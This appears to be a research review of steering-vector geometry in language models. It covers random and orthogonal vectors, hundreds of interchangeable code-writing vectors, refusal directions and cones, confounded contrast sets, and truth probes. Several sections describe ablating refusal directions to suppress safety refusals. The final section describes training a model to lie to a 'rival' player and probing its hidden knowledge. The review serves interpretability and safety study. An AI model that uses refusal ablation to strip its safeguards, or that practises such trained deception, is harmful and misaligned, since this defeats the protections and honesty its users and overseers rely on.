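An appendix to an early version of the paper offers an explanation that fits the logit results better than the null space does. It estimates that only 20–25% of a random vector's squared length lies in the null space. In this account, the rest affects the output, but its effects on different tokens are unsystematic and tend to average out, unlike the steady effect of v.

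If this is right, v⊥ changes the output while leaving the average trait score about the same. The two steering vectors would then be equivalent only in that score, and not observationally equivalent under the paper's definition, which requires the same outputs.

The latest version gives much larger null spaces, 94% of the dimensions for Llama and 86% for Qwen. These percentages don't match the reported ranks of 57 and 139. They would if the models had 1,000 dimensions instead of 4,096 and 2,048, so the denominator may be wrong. But even with a null space of 94%, a random orthogonal vector is a poor substitute for a null-space vector, because about 6% of its squared length would lie outside the null space. The component outside would be about a quarter as long as the vector itself (√0.06 ≈ 0.24).

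Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge some of these problems. In the three-trait version, they list as limitations that they tested few models and traits, used only middle layers, and relied on lexical heuristics. They also say they did not measure the null space directly or test whether the parts of a vector inside and outside it respond differently to new prompts. They recommend human evaluation and direct measurement for future work.

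### Random vectors in other studies

No one seems to have published a replication of these experiments. But other researchers have steered models with random vectors, usually as a control, and their results make the early figure of 95–100% look even less like a real steering effect.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares difference-of-means vectors with random vectors of the same length. Across 109 combinations of settings, the real vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on held-out examples, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.105 to 0.144. The random vectors shifted it by 0.001. Vectors computed after shuffling the labels of the contrast examples and control vectors matched to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real ones did also had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the effect is specific to the learned direction,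 but that this doesn't make the direction a unique representation of the behaviour.

*Angular Steering* (2025) steers by rotating activations within a plane. When two random directions defined the plane, five of the six models showed little or no steering effect. When one direction was random and the other was the refusal direction, steering still worked but became weaker and less smooth in most models. This is only indirect evidence about v + v⊥, because rotation isn't the same as adding a vector, but it suggests that a random direction can interfere with steering even when it has little or no steering effect by itself.

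A random vector can also change the measured behaviour. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo towards and away from an outcome labelled SOCIAL in generated stories. At one steering strength, a random orthogonal vector reduced the rate of that outcome by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. The vectors chosen with a probe changed it by +17.1 and −24.4 points, calculated by combining the paper's comparisons. The random vector's effect was between a quarter and two fifths as large. The study used only one random direction, so we can't tell how typical this is.

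Averages may hide effects on individual prompts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) splits a steering vector into a part along the difference vector for a particular test example and a part perpendicular to it, and treats the perpendicular part as able to help or hinder steering. Examples with similar difference vectors did not need similar steering strengths for the target concept to appear (correlation −0.034). The paper infers that we can't predict from the difference vector which perpendicular directions an example is sensitive to. If so, the same v⊥ might strengthen steering on some prompts and weaken it on others, leaving the average almost unchanged.

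### What a sound equivalence test would need

The simplest improvement would be to score unsteered replies and compare *changes* in the score. If S is the average score, the share of v's effect that remains after adding v⊥ is

(S(v + v⊥) − S(no steering)) / (S(v) − S(no steering))

In the invented politeness example, this gives 100% if only v works and 200% if both vectors work. If neither works, it gives 0/0, which shows the experimenter that there is no steering effect to compare. Before comparing vectors from its seven prompt types, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* rightly reports that all seven types had a positive effect on average. It also finds that steering often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples, which is a good reason to report results for each prompt as well as the average.

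The experimenter should also decide in advance the largest difference that is too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. Suppose the limit is a d of 0.2 in either direction. The standard equivalence test uses a 90% confidence interval, which extends about 0.23 to each side with 100 independent replies per condition, so the test would fail to show equivalence even if the measured difference were zero. The experimenter would need about 430 replies per condition to have an 80% chance of confirming equivalence between two vectors with identical effects. Using the same prompts in both conditions could reduce that number.

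A test of Proposition 1 itself should use the Jacobian to choose the added vector. The matrix K that Bushnaq and colleagues describe can identify the direction with the smallest average first-order effect across many prompts. The experimenter can then add a vector v₀ in that direction to v, measure how much the logits change on new prompts, and compare this with the change from adding a random vector of the same length. Steering with v₀ alone should barely change the logits.

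Repeating the test with longer and longer versions of v₀ would also help expose small but nonzero effects. Fernando and Guitchounts measured large but finite condition numbers, so I expect most candidates to fail at some length. But if v₀ still left the logits unchanged at ten times the length of v, an experimenter could treat v and v + v₀ as equivalent for most practical purposes.

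## Several different directions that produce one behaviour

Adding a random vector to a working steering vector gives only weak evidence that the steering vector is not unique, because the random vector may do nothing by itself. The evidence is stronger when several vectors point in different directions and each one works alone. An extreme example is the forum post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, in which Jacob G-W (2024) reported hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that each made the same small model answer in code.

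### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

The experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. It started from a vector v of length 7 that made the model write Python when added at layer 8. An earlier search method had found v without contrast examples, by looking for vectors of a fixed length that change the activations at layer 16 as much as possible.

To find each substitute, Jacob G-W used gradient descent, adjusting a new vector in small steps to bring the average layer-16 activation under it closer to the average under v. After each step, the procedure removed any component of the new vector along v or any earlier substitute, so it could not return to those directions.

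This produced 1,558 vectors before the remaining ones shrank to zero. The first several hundred made the model write code, mostly in Python. On the test prompt, its next-token probabilities stayed close to those under v until about the 700th vector. Some vectors began to fail in the high 800s, and after about the 1,030th most replies contained no code. The early substitutes were much longer than v, around 20 in length. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, they stopped working.

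All of these vectors might work through a single direction. Suppose that the model's tendency to write code depends only on the component along a unit vector g. If m vectors are mutually perpendicular, the squares of their cosines with g add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors can each have a cosine of up to 1/√800, or about 0.035. At a length of 20, each would have a component of 0.7 along g. The original vector, at length 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to have the same component. Readers of the post proposed a version of this explanation, which would account for the extra length of the substitutes.

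However, it doesn't fit what happened when Jacob G-W averaged the vectors. If 20 vectors each have a component of 0.7 along g, their average does too, so it should also make the model write code. It didn't. The average of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 has a length of only about 4.5, and scaled-up averages did produce code. (For some other behaviours, scaled-up averages were less reliable.)

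Length therefore seems to matter separately from the component along any one direction, which suggests a nonlinear response. For example, the effect might depend on the squared length of the push within some large set of dimensions. A single vector of length 20 would then have an effect of 400, the plain average 20, and the rescaled average 400 again. This matches the reported pattern, and in such a model no direction within the set is special.

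The post and its readers offered other explanations:

- The model may store a common concept such as coding several times over, so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with other concepts.
- Each vector may promote a different token that often appears in code, after which the model continues in the same vein.
- The vectors may be unnatural inputs that happen to trigger the behaviour.

Jacob G-W doubted that a model would need 800 copies of a concept, but noted that the vectors worked on other prompts, which is some evidence that they are not flukes. At first, rarer behaviours seemed to have fewer vectors, as the first explanation predicts, but a later look at the outputs suggested around 800 for those too. If the number hardly depends on the concept, it seems more likely to be a property of the layers or the search procedure than of how the model stores coding.

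The search trained the code vectors to produce similar activations at layer 16. One reader compared these activations and found that they were very similar under different code vectors, but not under random ones. Nonlinear layers can turn perpendicular inputs into nearly parallel outputs. The comparison confirms that the training worked, but doesn't explain why it has so many solutions.

### Substitutes for other behaviours

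Nearly perpendicular vectors can produce similar behaviour even when no one has searched for them. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, steered a model towards the writing styles of individual scientists. They computed one set of vectors from differences in activations and trained a network to predict another. The two sets were nearly perpendicular but received similar style scores from a classifier. The score's useful range is narrow, though. The scientists' own abstracts scored 53.2%, and abstracts from a model with no information about the author scored 31.0% because the classifier also responds to topic.

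*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares vectors trained to reproduce the effect of a written instruction. Methods that could add a vector at every layer produced quite different vectors, even at layers where the resulting activations closely matched those produced by the instruction. Methods that steered at only one layer produced more similar vectors. We would expect this if there are many ways to divide the same total effect between layers.

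Training does not always find a perpendicular steering vector that works as well as the original. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors that improve a model's performance on mathematics problems. At layers 14 and 15, they then trained new vectors constrained to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither worked as well. High-dimensional activations may therefore not always contain an equally effective perpendicular vector, or ordinary training may have failed to find one.

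### From one refusal direction to cones

Researchers have studied this question most for refusal. Arditi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a one-dimensional subspace mediates refusal in each of the 13 models they studied. They kept the best of many candidate vectors, a method that can show that a single direction is enough, but not that it is the only one.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of taking a difference of means. They looked for directions that increase refusal when added and reduce it when ablated, while leaving ordinary replies alone. They then extended the search from single directions to whole regions. Given N mutually perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N of length 1, the region consists of all combinations

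r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Such a region is a cone. With two vectors it is a quarter of a plane. Negative values are excluded because subtracting a refusal direction would weaken refusal.

The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions became less effective as the cones gained dimensions, but the decline was smaller in larger Qwen2.5 models. Larger models may have more room for separate directions because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the largest of these models and 1,536 in the smallest).

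A single mechanism can produce a cone of working directions. Suppose refusal depends only on the component along g = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5. Each of the five axes has a cosine of about 0.45 with g, and every direction between them has a higher one. Adding a vector in any of these directions therefore raises refusal by increasing the component along g. In an N-dimensional cone of this kind, the cosine at the edges is 1/√N, so the weakest directions get weaker as N grows, as they did in the experiment.

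Ablation is a harder test for this explanation. If an activation's refusal component lies along g, ablating a direction whose cosine with g is c removes only a fraction c² of that component. At the edge of the five-dimensional cone, this fraction is 20%, and the experimenter can't compensate by increasing α as they could with addition. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating directions from the cones also reduced refusal. A single direction g could still explain this if the model is so close to a threshold that losing a fifth of the component makes it answer instead of refusing. Otherwise, refusal must depend on more than g.

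### Perpendicular directions need not be independent

It is tempting to treat perpendicular directions as separate controls. Within one layer this is correct. If r and v are perpendicular, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged:

rᵀ(h − v vᵀh) = rᵀh − (rᵀv)(vᵀh) = rᵀh

But later layers process the altered activation and may write something different along r. Suppose the activation is (3, 0, 4) and the next layer adds the first number to the second, giving (3, 3, 4). If an experimenter ablates the first direction, the layer receives (0, 0, 4) and outputs it unchanged. Ablating the first direction has therefore changed the output along the second from 3 to 0, although the two directions are perpendicular.

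Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interference in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction and tracked how strongly the activations pointed along each. Ablating either direction made the activations in later layers point less strongly along the other.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. To test whether directions λ and μ satisfy it, an experimenter would:

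1. run the model normally and record the cosine between the activation and λ at each layer;
2. run it again while ablating μ at every layer, so that each layer receives an already ablated activation, and record the cosines with λ again;
3. check that the two runs give the same cosine with λ at every layer;
4. repeat the procedure with λ and μ exchanged.

Exact equality is unrealistic because ablating μ shortens the activation, which slightly changes its cosine with λ even if nothing else happens. The researchers instead trained directions to make the squared differences small, averaged over the layers, at the last token of each prompt.

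Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference of means and of each other. Later directions had weaker effects on refusal than earlier ones, but still much stronger effects than random vectors. Ablating several of these directions together reduced refusal more than ablating one, whereas combining differences of means from several layers did not improve on using one. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

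Representational independence shows that neither direction acts through the other, but both may still act through the same part of the model. Suppose that a later layer computes a refusal score, h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activation's components along the two directions. Ablating the first direction doesn't change h₂, and ablating both lowers the score more than ablating one. The two directions pass the test for representational independence and their effects add up, even though the same layer computes the score from both.

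The training may also have favoured similar mechanisms. The researchers trained all the directions on the same target replies, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They had generated those replies by intervening on the original difference of means, so the training optimised each new direction to reproduce the original one's effects.

### How many directions control requires

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions an experimenter has to use at once to control a behaviour. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if control improves or stays the same as the number of directions rises to t, and barely improves after that. This has to hold both for adding a combination of the directions and for ablating all of them.

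Many different directions may each be enough to control a behaviour by itself. So the finding that one direction is enough is compatible with a five-dimensional cone in which every direction works.

The researchers built sets of one, two, three and five directions from 200 pairs of contrasting examples. They counted a reply as a success only if steering changed the behaviour as intended and the text stayed coherent. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, a single direction was enough to steer the refusals that come from safety training.

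They extracted directions in three ways and report that distinct directions gave comparable control. All three methods worked on Qwen, and two worked on Llama. But those two are closely related, because K-means with a single cluster gives the difference of means, and singular value decomposition usually gives a similar direction when the average difference is large. The third method, principal component analysis, subtracts the average difference before finding directions, so its success on Qwen is better evidence that a different direction can produce the same behaviour.

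Even five directions, however, did not reliably control instructed refusal, in which the model is told to turn down every request, including harmless ones. In Llama, adding directions had some effect, which levelled off at about three, but ablation did not work in any setting. In Qwen, ablation changed the behaviour but made the replies less coherent. Directions extracted from safety refusals also did little to suppress instructed refusals.

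Wang and colleagues infer that instructed refusal has a richer geometry, but their contrast examples might partly explain this result. For safety refusals, they compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts before the model replied. For instructed refusals, they compared activations at the end of complete replies, some of which refused and some of which complied. An activation at that point may reflect what the model has just written more than what made it refuse. If so, five directions from a better contrast might be enough.

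### Different kinds of refusal

"Refusal" also covers replies that decline for different reasons, such as a harmful request, an image the model can't see, or an incomplete question. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a difference of means for each of 11 such categories. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

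When the researchers steered with each of the vectors, the effects on refusal were nearly the same. In Gemma, the steered model refused 92–100% of the prompts that called for refusal and 93–100% of the harmless ones. But these rates are close to the maximum, where even quite different vectors would look alike. There were exceptions too. In Qwen-7B, the vector for incomplete requests left refusal rates at about 50%, the same as without steering. (The researchers had chosen the test prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of them.)

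The replies also differed in content. Vectors from requests that treat the model as a person led to refusals stressing that it isn't human, and vectors from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. These vectors are therefore not observationally equivalent. They seem equivalent only when the experimenter scores each reply as a yes or no.

Joad and colleagues looked for common parts using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They found a small core of dictionary entries that many categories shared and a longer list of entries specific to one or a few. This could produce the observed cosines. If two vectors have the same length and each consists of a shared part plus a remainder perpendicular to the shared part and to the other remainder, their cosine equals the shared part's fraction of the squared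 length, so a cosine of 0.5 would mean that half of the squared length is shared.

Some of what the vectors share may be unrelated to refusal. Most of the 11 vectors were computed by comparison with the same set of harmless prompts, so anything unusual about that set affects all of those vectors.

Ablation gave clearer evidence that refusal has separate parts. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories weakened refusal in every category. These results are consistent with a shared component plus additional parts for particular kinds of refusal.

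*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it takes more principal components to explain 80% of the variation in activations when a model mistakenly refuses harmless requests than when it refuses harmful ones. But this measures how varied the activations are, and some of that variation may not affect whether the model refuses.

### Different vectors that use the same circuit

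To find out whether different vectors work in the same way, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effects of three refusal vectors added at the same layer through the model. One was the difference of means, one was trained on examples of the desired replies, and one was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.10 to 0.42.

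The researchers treated the model as a network of connections between attention heads, MLPs and the output. For each connection, they estimated how much of the steering effect passes through it. They then looked for a small circuit, a subset of connections that preserves most of the effect when all the others keep their unsteered values. They measured the preserved share as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

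where m measures the model's preference for the steered token over the unsteered one, C is the circuit, M is the full set of connections and ∅ is the empty set. For the difference of means, about 10% of the connections reached a faithfulness of 0.85. In Gemma 2 2B this was 900 of 8,790.

Cheng and colleagues compared smaller and larger circuits from the three vectors and found that the larger circuit typically contained at least about 90% of the smaller one's connections. When they steered with one vector but kept only the circuit found for another, most of the steering effect remained. Random circuits twice as large preserved less than 10% of it.

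The swap is stronger evidence than the overlap, because it tests whether the circuits perform the same function. But the experiments covered only refusal. The same connections might carry the effect of almost any strong vector added at that layer, in which case the overlap would be weak evidence about refusal in particular. Steering towards an unrelated behaviour through the refusal circuit would test this.

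The researchers also examined how the vectors act on attention. An attention head calculates scores that determine how much each token position draws on the others, and separately determines what information to copy. The difference-of-means vector lost 8.83% of its performance on average when the researchers froze all the scores at their unsteered values, and 64% when they froze the copied information. The vector mostly changes what information attention heads copy, and has little effect on which positions they copy it from.

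Each vector also kept most of its effect after the researchers set 85–96% of its entries to zero, depending on the model. The remaining entries overlapped between the three vectors more than chance would predict. This suggests a common core, but the selection method makes overlap more likely. It keeps the entries to which the model's output is most sensitive, and that sensitivity depends largely on the model, not on the starting vector. The overlap is therefore better evidence that the output responds to similar changes in all three cases than that the three training methods independently found the same entries.

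Vectors with low pairwise cosines can still share an effective direction. If each vector has a cosine of c with one effective direction g, and their remaining components are orthogonal to each other, the cosine between any two vectors is c². Pairwise cosines from 0.10 to 0.42 then correspond to c between about 0.32 and 0.65, which is enough for each vector to have a substantial effect through g.

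### One mechanism, several, or an artefact

Different directions may produce the same behaviour for at least three reasons. They may act on the same mechanism in different ways. The model may have several mechanisms that each produce the behaviour. Or the optimisation may have found vectors that trigger the behaviour but play no part in how the model normally produces it. The table shows what we would expect to see in each case.

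| Observation | One mechanism, many routes | Several mechanisms | Artefact of optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in later layers | Become similar | Stay different | Similar if the training demanded it |
| Blocking the circuit that one vector uses | Stops the other vectors too | Leaves some of them working | Could go either way |
| Component along the direction on ordinary text | Varies with the behaviour for some directions | Varies with the behaviour for each mechanism | Unrelated to the behaviour |
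| Length needed for an effect | Similar to natural differences for some directions | Similar to natural differences | Often much greater |

Sinii and colleagues found that their mathematics vectors raised the same test scores in Qwen2.5-Math-7B through two different mechanisms. They told the mechanisms apart by comparing the average change each vector caused in the model's final activation. Vectors added at any layer before the last caused similar changes, with cosines of at least 0.75. The vector added at the last layer caused a different change, with a cosine of around 0.21 to the others. It worked largely by making the model start its answer with the word "To", and adding that word to the prompt instead gave about 75% of the vector's improvement.

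Blocking experiments would be especially useful for the refusal vectors. Cheng and colleagues kept one vector's circuit and switched off the rest. A blocking experiment would switch off that circuit instead and steer with another vector. If the second vector still worked, the model would have a route to refusal that bypasses the circuit. One such experiment might not be conclusive, since several circuits can sometimes account for the same behaviour.

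The third row of the table requires no steering. Jacob G-W suggested having the model write code many times and checking whether any of the 800 vectors are strongly present in its activations. For the independent refusal directions, Wollschläger and colleagues constructed inputs that reduced the activation's component along one of them, so text can change that component. But they optimised the inputs to do this, and ordinary text may not affect it in the same way.

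The evidence suggests that the code vectors are artefacts. They had to be nearly three times as long as the original, the search required them to agree in later layers, and it found a similar number for unrelated behaviours. The refusal vectors of Joad and colleagues are less likely to be artefacts because they are differences between averages of natural activations, although such differences can still reflect something other than refusal.

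Safety refusal looks most like one mechanism that many different directions can activate, given the interchangeable circuits and the success of single directions. Refusal in general seems to involve several mechanisms, because ablating the safety direction leaves many other refusals in place. If so, an experimenter might be able to identify the component that drives safety refusals even though more than one steering vector activates it.

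## When the contrast examples differ in more than one way

A difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, so it may not isolate what drives a behaviour, even if only one component drives it. If the correct answers in a dataset are also longer and more confident than the wrong ones, a vector labelled "correctness" will contain length and confidence too. Statisticians call this confounding. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as typical confounds, and notes that some imbalance can remain even after an experimenter balances the examples.

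### The difference of means as a weighted sum

Suppose that each concept k adds its own vector u_k to the activation, in proportion to the amount c_k of that concept in the text:

h = b + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + noise

Here b is the part that all texts share. Subtracting the averages of the two sets cancels b and, with enough examples, nearly all of the noise:

v = Δ₁u₁ + Δ₂u₂ + …

The weight Δ_k is the average amount of concept k in one set minus the average amount in the other. A concept that affects activations is absent from v only if its weight is zero. Real concepts may also interact, and the formula doesn't include interactions.

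Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and correctness adds (1, 0) to it while confidence adds (0, 5). An experimenter compares correct answers with wrong ones, so the weight for correctness is 1. If 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones are confident, the weight for confidence is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and v = (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 5) = (1, 3). This vector is 72 degrees from the correctness direction and 18 degrees from the confidence direction. More examples with the same proportions would give a more precise estimate of (1, 3), but wouldn't bring it closer to (1, 0).

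| Contrast examples | Weight for correctness | Weight for confidence | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (80% confident) minus wrong (20%) | 1 | 0.6 | (1, 3) |
| Correct (50% confident) minus wrong (50%) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Correct (20% confident) minus wrong (80%) | 1 | −0.6 | (1, −3) |
| Wrong (80% confident) minus wrong (20%) | 0 | 0.6 | (0, 3) |

The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) come from examples with the same labels, but their cosine similarity is −0.8. The vector (0, 3) has no correctness component, yet its cosine similarity with (1, 3) is 0.95.

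*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a real example from work by Erogullari and colleagues. In a collection of celebrity portrait photographs, beards and neckties appeared almost only on men, and the directions computed for the two were nearly the same. Steering an image generator towards neckties also produced moustaches.

### A reasoning repair that changed only the label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a steering vector that seemed to improve a model's logical reasoning. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a premise ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailment questions right and all the contradiction questions wrong. Contrasting the questions it got right with those it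 got wrong therefore also meant contrasting entailment questions with contradiction questions.

Steering only on the contradiction questions raised accuracy on them from 0% to 100%. But when the researchers used the same vector on 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the logit of the favoured label gave the same accuracy as steering. Adding the vector just as the model wrote its label produced the whole improvement, while adding it only during the written reasoning before the label produced none.

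These results are good evidence that the vector made one label more likely and did not improve the reasoning. Another control is harder to interpret. A vector computed after randomly shuffling the success and failure labels also turned every answer into "contradiction", although shuffling should make the two groups' average activations nearly equal. The researchers rescaled their vectors to a fixed length, which may have magnified a small leftover difference between the averages. That difference would tend to lie along the direction in which the activations vary most.

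### Correct answers and probable answers

A model usually gives correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones, so probability is a confound for correctness. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that answer probability explains many of the directions that researchers have labelled correctness, safety or social bias in question answering.

Many different replies can lead to the same answer. The *mass* of an answer a to a question q is the total probability of all of them:

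m_q(a) = sum of P(y | q) over all replies y that give answer a

If a model writes 100 replies to a maths problem, and 70 reach the answer 12, another 20 reach 15 and the last 10 reach 9, the estimated masses of these answers are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The replies that reach a given answer form that answer's "basin". For multiple-choice questions, Yu and colleagues calculate mass from the logits of the option letters. They average over different orders of the options so that a preference for one letter, such as A, doesn't favour any answer.

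The hypothesis has two parts. Before the model answers, one direction in its activations indicates how concentrated the mass is on a few answers. After an answer, another direction indicates how much mass that answer has. To test the first part, the researchers measured concentration as the sum of the squared masses (0.54 in the example) and trained probes to predict it from activations at the last token of the prompt. Given two new questions, the probes picked the one with the higher concentration 63–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

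In the second part, Yu and colleagues trained probes on two kinds of answer pairs to separate correctness from mass. In *aligned* pairs, the correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one, and in *conflict* pairs it had much less. The correct answer was the positive example in both, so a probe that responded only to correctness would learn the same direction from either kind.

Yu and colleagues tested the probes with four models on three multiple-choice datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety). For each held-out question, they checked whether the probe gave the correct answer its highest score. The baseline chose the answer whose text had the highest average log-probability per token. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, probes trained on aligned pairs did better than the baseline, and probes trained on conflict pairs did worse.

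### Probes that never saw a correct answer

The researchers also trained probes only on wrong answers. For each of 100 questions, they trained the probes to score the wrong answer with the most mass above the wrong answer with the least. The table shows how often these probes chose the correct answer from all the answers to new questions.

| Model | ARC-Challenge: baseline | ARC-Challenge: wrong-answer probe | SafetyBench: baseline | SafetyBench: wrong-answer probe |
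|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% | 55.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 45.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% |

A probe can therefore look like a correctness detector even if it was never trained on correctness. In the last row of the earlier table, for example, contrasting wrong answers with other wrong answers gives nearly the same vector as contrasting correct answers with wrong ones.

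However, the baseline may make the probes look better than they are. It scores each answer without showing the model the other options, whereas the masses come from the model choosing between them. Choosing the answer with the most mass would be a more informative baseline.

I think the harder problem is that answer mass is confounded with what the model represents as correct. On a conflict question, the model gives a wrong answer more probability than the right one, perhaps because it represents the wrong answer as correct. A direction that tracks what the model represents as correct would then also reverse between aligned and conflict pairs. So these experiments are strong evidence against a direction that tracks the dataset's answer key regardless of what the model represents as correct, but they don't show whether the direction tracks probability or something like belief.

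Results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are less clear. The researchers trained probes on sampled replies from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then used each probe to choose one of 128 replies to each of 188 new problems. The aligned probe chose a correct reply 78.7% of the time and the conflict probe 70.7%. If the conflict probe had learned only to prefer low-mass answers, it would have chosen rare answers, which are usually wrong, so it may have learned something about correctness besides mass. It may also have learned very little, since even a random choice does well when most of a model's replies are correct. In a comparison across four other models, aligned training again did better than conflict training, but with Gemma-3-4B both probes beat the baseline.

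### A fixed vector whose effect reverses

To make a steering vector, Yu and colleagues averaged the difference between the activations for correct and wrong answers over aligned questions, 100 from BBQ and 300 from SafetyBench. They then added this vector, unchanged, while Gemma-3-4B processed new aligned and conflict questions. It raised the log-probability of the correct answer more than that of the wrong one on aligned questions, but favoured the wrong answer on conflict questions. In both cases, it favoured the answer that was already more probable.

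For example, suppose that steering multiplies the log-odds between two answers by 1.5. If the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.7, it rises to about 0.78, but if it starts at 0.3, it falls to about 0.22. Such a vector makes the model more confident in whichever answer was already more likely, so it improves accuracy only on questions where that answer was correct.

The researchers computed this vector from aligned questions only, which confounded mass with correctness. Most ordinary datasets probably have the same problem, because models answer most of the questions in them correctly. But a vector computed from equal numbers of aligned and conflict questions might not reverse.

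In a separate analysis, Yu and colleagues computed one vector from 80 aligned pairs and another from 80 conflict pairs, again subtracting wrong from correct. When projected onto a plane, the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, like (1, 3) and (1, −3) in the earlier example. We'd expect this if mass affects the activations more than correctness does. However, the plane showed only the two directions in which the pairs varied most, so the vectors may share a correctness component that isn't visible in it.

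The main experiments cover four models from two families, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most use a fixed list of possible answers. The steering experiments use only one model and two datasets. The results provide little evidence about traits such as politeness, which have no short list of answers whose probabilities an experimenter could compare. The subtitle, "We are not probing or steering concepts", is therefore much broader than the paper's evidence.

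### Truth directions found without labels

Researchers met an earlier form of this problem when they tried to find what a model knows without telling the method which statements are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search. The method turns each question into a pair of texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". It then looks for a probe p whose outputs behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation, by minimising the sum over all questions of

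[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question contains the letter k, gives a solution just as truth does. Let p(x⁺) be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x⁻) be the reverse. The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the total loss is zero, the lowest possible value. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can compute every such property or that training would find it.

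"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" shows that training can find the wrong property. The experiment asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether movie reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Principal component analysis and a clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word instead of by sentiment, so their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Contrast-consistent search also sorted by the added word from many of its random starting points.

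In a more realistic test, the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

Labels would solve the problem in both tests. The added words and opinions were random, so they were equally common in positive and negative reviews, and their weight in a labelled difference of means would be close to zero. A supervised probe worked well in all of the paper's experiments. But labels don't help with a property that always accompanies truth in the training examples.

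### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Later work on truth probes has mostly used labels. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of them and on short question-answering tasks, which makes a superficial confound, such as a particular wording, less likely. The paper still warns that its probes may capture what people widely believe as well as what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly raises the possibility that truth probes track how coherent or likely a statement is.

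Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that separates the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be detecting either one.

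Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied on every rival trial in the test. A probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. (AUROC is the probability that a random trial with bit 1 gets a higher score than a random trial with bit 0, so 0.5 is chance.) The probe still separated the two bit values, but in reverse order. On rival trials the expected answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer. Probes trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit. They also had about twice as many training examples, so separating truth from the expected answer may not account for the whole improvement.

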